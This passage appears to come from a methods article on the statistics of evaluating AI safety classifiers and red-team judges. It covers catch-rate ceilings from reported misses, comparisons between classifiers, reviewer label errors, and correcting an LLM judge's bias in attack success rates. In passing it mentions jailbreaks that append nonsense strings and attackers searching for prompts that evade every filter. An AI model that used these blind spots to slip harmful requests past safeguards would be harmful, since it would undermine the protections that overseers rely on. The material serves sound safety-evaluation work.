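In the example, 600 catches and 150 confirmed reports of misses mean the catch rate is at most 80%, or 83% if up to a fifth of the reports might not be genuine. Combined with the sample of 2,000, the 80% limit narrows the range for the catch rate from 18–98% to about 18–80%. The limit holds no matter who reports misses or how few people do, and more confirmed reports can only lower it.

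It does have other conditions:

- Each report must concern a different exchange, and all of them must come from the same traffic as the catches.
- The reviewer who confirms a report must apply the same policy to the same evidence as the original decision. If the policy has become stricter since, a confirmed report doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake.
- $T$ must include every correct catch within the scope of the claim. If a second filter caught another 200 harmful exchanges and the operator left them out, the ceiling for the safeguards as a whole would be 80% when it should be 84%.
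- If $T$ comes from a sample, the formula needs its upper confidence limit. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of 100 removals, all correct, and five confirmed misses. The true recall can be as high as 95.2%, but an auditor who estimated precision at 95% would calculate a ceiling of 95.0%.

The simplest safe assumption about $T$ is that every flag was correct. In the main illustration, a platform removes a million items and confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall can't exceed 87.7%, so the platform falls short of a 95% target.

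The ceiling can show that a classifier is worse than claimed, but it can't show that the classifier is good, because misses may go unreported. This is a serious problem for chatbots, since someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon is unlikely to report it. Reports should be more useful for harms with a victim who notices, such as harassment. Agarwal and colleagues present only theory so far and have not tested the method on a platform's records.

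### Comparing classifiers without counting the misses

An operator who only needs to choose between two classifiers can avoid most of this work. Run both on the same traffic and review everything that either one flags. Suppose the harmful exchanges divide up like this:

| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 300 | 120 |
| A does not flag | 60 | unknown |

A caught 420 and B caught 360. If the traffic contained $H$ harmful exchanges in total, the ratio of the catch rates is

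$$\frac{c_A}{c_B} = \frac{420/H}{360/H} = \frac{420}{360} \approx 1.17.$$

The unknown $H$ cancels, so A's catch rate is 17% higher than B's in relative terms. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.09 to 1.25. McNemar's test also works here, because it uses only the counts 120 and 60.

Medical researchers have long used this ratio for screening, where doctors can't justify a biopsy for every patient with a negative result. For example, *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions* (Coibion, 1994) divided one test's detection rate by the other's.

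The absolute catch rates remain unknown, and they can make the same ratio mean very different things:

| Harmful exchanges in total | A's catch rate | B's catch rate | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 87.5% | 75% | 60 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 42% | 36% | 580 | 640 |
| 4,800 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 4,380 | 4,440 |

Switching from B to A halves the number of misses in the first row but hardly changes it in the last, where neither classifier is much use.

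Estimating the total number of harmful exchanges from the overlap, as biologists do when they mark and recapture animals, would give too low a number, perhaps by a lot. A caught 300 of the 360 exchanges that B caught, or 83%. If A caught the same share of all harmful exchanges, its 420 catches would imply a total of about 504. This assumes that the two classifiers' catches are independent, but both are more likely to catch blatant requests. Agarwal and colleagues reject the same method for combining audits with user appeals, for the same reason.

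*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports absolute rates, on the assumption that a woman who was negative on all three screening tests almost certainly had no disease. Safety testers should be slower to assume that a prompt is harmless because no filter flagged it, since an attacker may look for a harmful prompt that gets past them all.

The review also gives the ratio of the false-positive rates. If A wrongly flagged 500 exchanges and B wrongly flagged 250, A's false-positive rate is twice B's, so its higher catch rate may just reflect a stricter threshold. The operator can still compare the expected harm from their errors without knowing $H$. A has 60 fewer misses and 250 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is at least 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

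Both classifiers must process the same complete exchanges. If A blocks a conversation at the second message, B cannot flag the fifth. Running both without blocking, or replaying stored logs, avoids this problem.

Sometimes the two classifiers have to run on separate traffic, for example with half of the users assigned to each. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that the ratio of detected cases still estimates the ratio of catch rates if both groups have the same prevalence. Random assignment ensures this at first, but people may then drop out for reasons related to the outcome. In their medical example, more women withdrew after being assigned the more burdensome test, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk. Similarly, if attackers blocked by A gave up and this halved the harmful traffic in A's group, A's catch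 rate would appear to be half that of an equally good B.

van de Ven and colleagues solve this by giving everyone who is positive on one test the other test as well. Suppose B also flags 71% of the harmful exchanges that A caught in A's group, and A flags 83% of those that B caught in B's group. The ratio of catch rates is 0.83/0.71, or 1.17 again, and it doesn't depend on how many harmful exchanges each group contained. The method assumes that a harmful exchange is equally likely to trigger both classifiers in either group, so it would fail if attackers changed their style as well as their numbers.

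### Wrong labels

All these calculations assume the reviewers are right. When harm is rare, even a tiny error rate can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the people who checked the 2,000 unflagged exchanges wrongly labelled 0.2% of the harmless ones as harmful. They would report about four false misses as well as the real one. Five misses in 2,000 would imply 2,500 in total, and the estimated catch rate would drop from 55% to 19%.

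*A Privacy-Preserving Distributed Medical Data Integration Security System for Accuracy Assessment* calculates the same effect for cancer screening, where researchers match screening results to cancer records. If the matching wrongly gives 0.2% of healthy people a cancer record, a test that catches 90% of cancers seems to catch only 73.7%. Apparent misses are so few that getting a second opinion on each one is an easy remedy.

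Reviewers can also overlook harm, which may make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier catches 500 of 1,000 harmful cases. If the reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful cases, whether or not the classifier caught them, the measured catch rate is still 50%. But if they recognise all 500 that the classifier caught and only 100 of those it missed, the measured rate rises to 500/600, or 83%. Such an overestimate is a particular risk when the reviewer is a language model trained on data similar to the classifier's.

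### How a judge's errors change an attack success rate

Red-team results depend on a judge too. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate. The judge counts a share $c_J$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a share $f_J$ of the failures. The measured rate $m$ is therefore, on average,

$$m = \alpha\, c_J + (1-\alpha) f_J.$$

This is the flag-rate formula again, with the judge as the classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show that an equally accurate judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system really succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. The error rates below follow from their figures:

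| | True success rate | Real successes counted | Failures wrongly counted | Judge's accuracy | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

B looks 14 points less safe.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases where a judge's errors probably depended on the system. One group of researchers noticed that Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that was rare in other models and that their judges often mistook for harmful behaviour. Errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, and a judge may be more likely to wrongly count the resulting confused answers as successes.

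Repeated attempts at a goal make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, 50 failed attempts at a goal have a 39% chance of producing at least one apparent success. A safeguard that no attack can beat would then have a measured attack success rate of 39% at the goal level.

### Correcting the judge

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

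$$\alpha = \frac{m - f_J}{c_J - f_J}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. It gives the right answer for both systems in the example, since (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 are both 0.5. It can't work if $c_J$ equals $f_J$, because the judge's verdicts then contain no information about success. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case.

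In practice, testers have to estimate $c_J$ and $f_J$ by comparing the judge with human labels. If they judge $n$ attacks and have human labels for $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{f_J(1-f_J)}{n_0} + \alpha^2\,\dfrac{c_J(1-c_J)}{n_1}}{(c_J-f_J)^2}.$$

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 attacks on system B, and testers estimate its error rates from 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures. The raw interval for the attack success rate, 57% to 63%, is narrow but wrong because it ignores the judge's errors. Correcting for them gives an interval of about 40% to 60%. Judging a million more attacks would shrink the margin only from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

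The testers would have had a smaller margin, 7 points, if they had ignored the judge and asked people to label 200 randomly chosen attacks on B. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is right equally often about successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time to beat human labels alone, even at a true success rate of 50%. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

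### Error rates that differ between systems

Human labels are expensive, so testers may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for every system. In the example, averaging the judge's rates over A and B gives $c_J$ = 83% and $f_J$ = 23%. Applying these to both systems gives corrected success rates of 38% for A and 62% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 14 points to 23 because it divides the gap by $c_J - f_J$, which is 0.6.

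Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this with real models. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. But $c_J - f_J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

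| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse than no correction. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

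In the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, the judge scores all of a system's responses and people label a random sample of them. Testers then adjust the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in that sample. If the judge marks 60% of all responses as successes and 59% of the labelled sample, where people mark 48%, the estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%. PPI++ is a version that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts agree poorly with people's. It was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, though it overstated the lead and its interval excluded the true value.

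Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains valid when the share of successes differs between the labelled set and the test, whereas prediction-powered inference can be biased. Fiedler worries more that the judge's error rates will differ between systems, and that is the greater danger when comparing safeguards. Testers avoid both problems if they can label a random sample of each system's own responses, so PPI++ is then the better default. The Rogan-Gladen correction is useful when the only labels come from an earlier test, but testers then have to check that the judge makes the same errors on the new system.

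Fiedler recommends reporting $c_J - f_J$ for each system, with an interval for the difference between systems. If that interval excludes zero, assuming shared error rates is hard to defend. An interval that includes zero does not guarantee that the assumption is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

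### Rare successes

Correcting the judge's overall rate works badly for strong safeguards, because false successes can outnumber real ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks really succeed, and the judge labels 95% of the successes and 3% of the failures as successes. It reports about 392 successes, of which 95 are real. If the testers estimate $f_J$ as 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate is about 2%, double the true value. If they estimate it as 4%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero.

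A better method is to have people check all 392 reported successes and a random sample of the other attacks, as with flagged and unflagged exchanges. If they confirm 95 successes and find no more in a sample of 1,000 others, the 95% upper limit on overlooked successes is 29, so between 0.95% and 1.24% of the attacks succeeded. This takes about 1,400 human labels. Using the same number of labels to estimate the judge's error rates would leave a margin of about one percentage point either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 2%.
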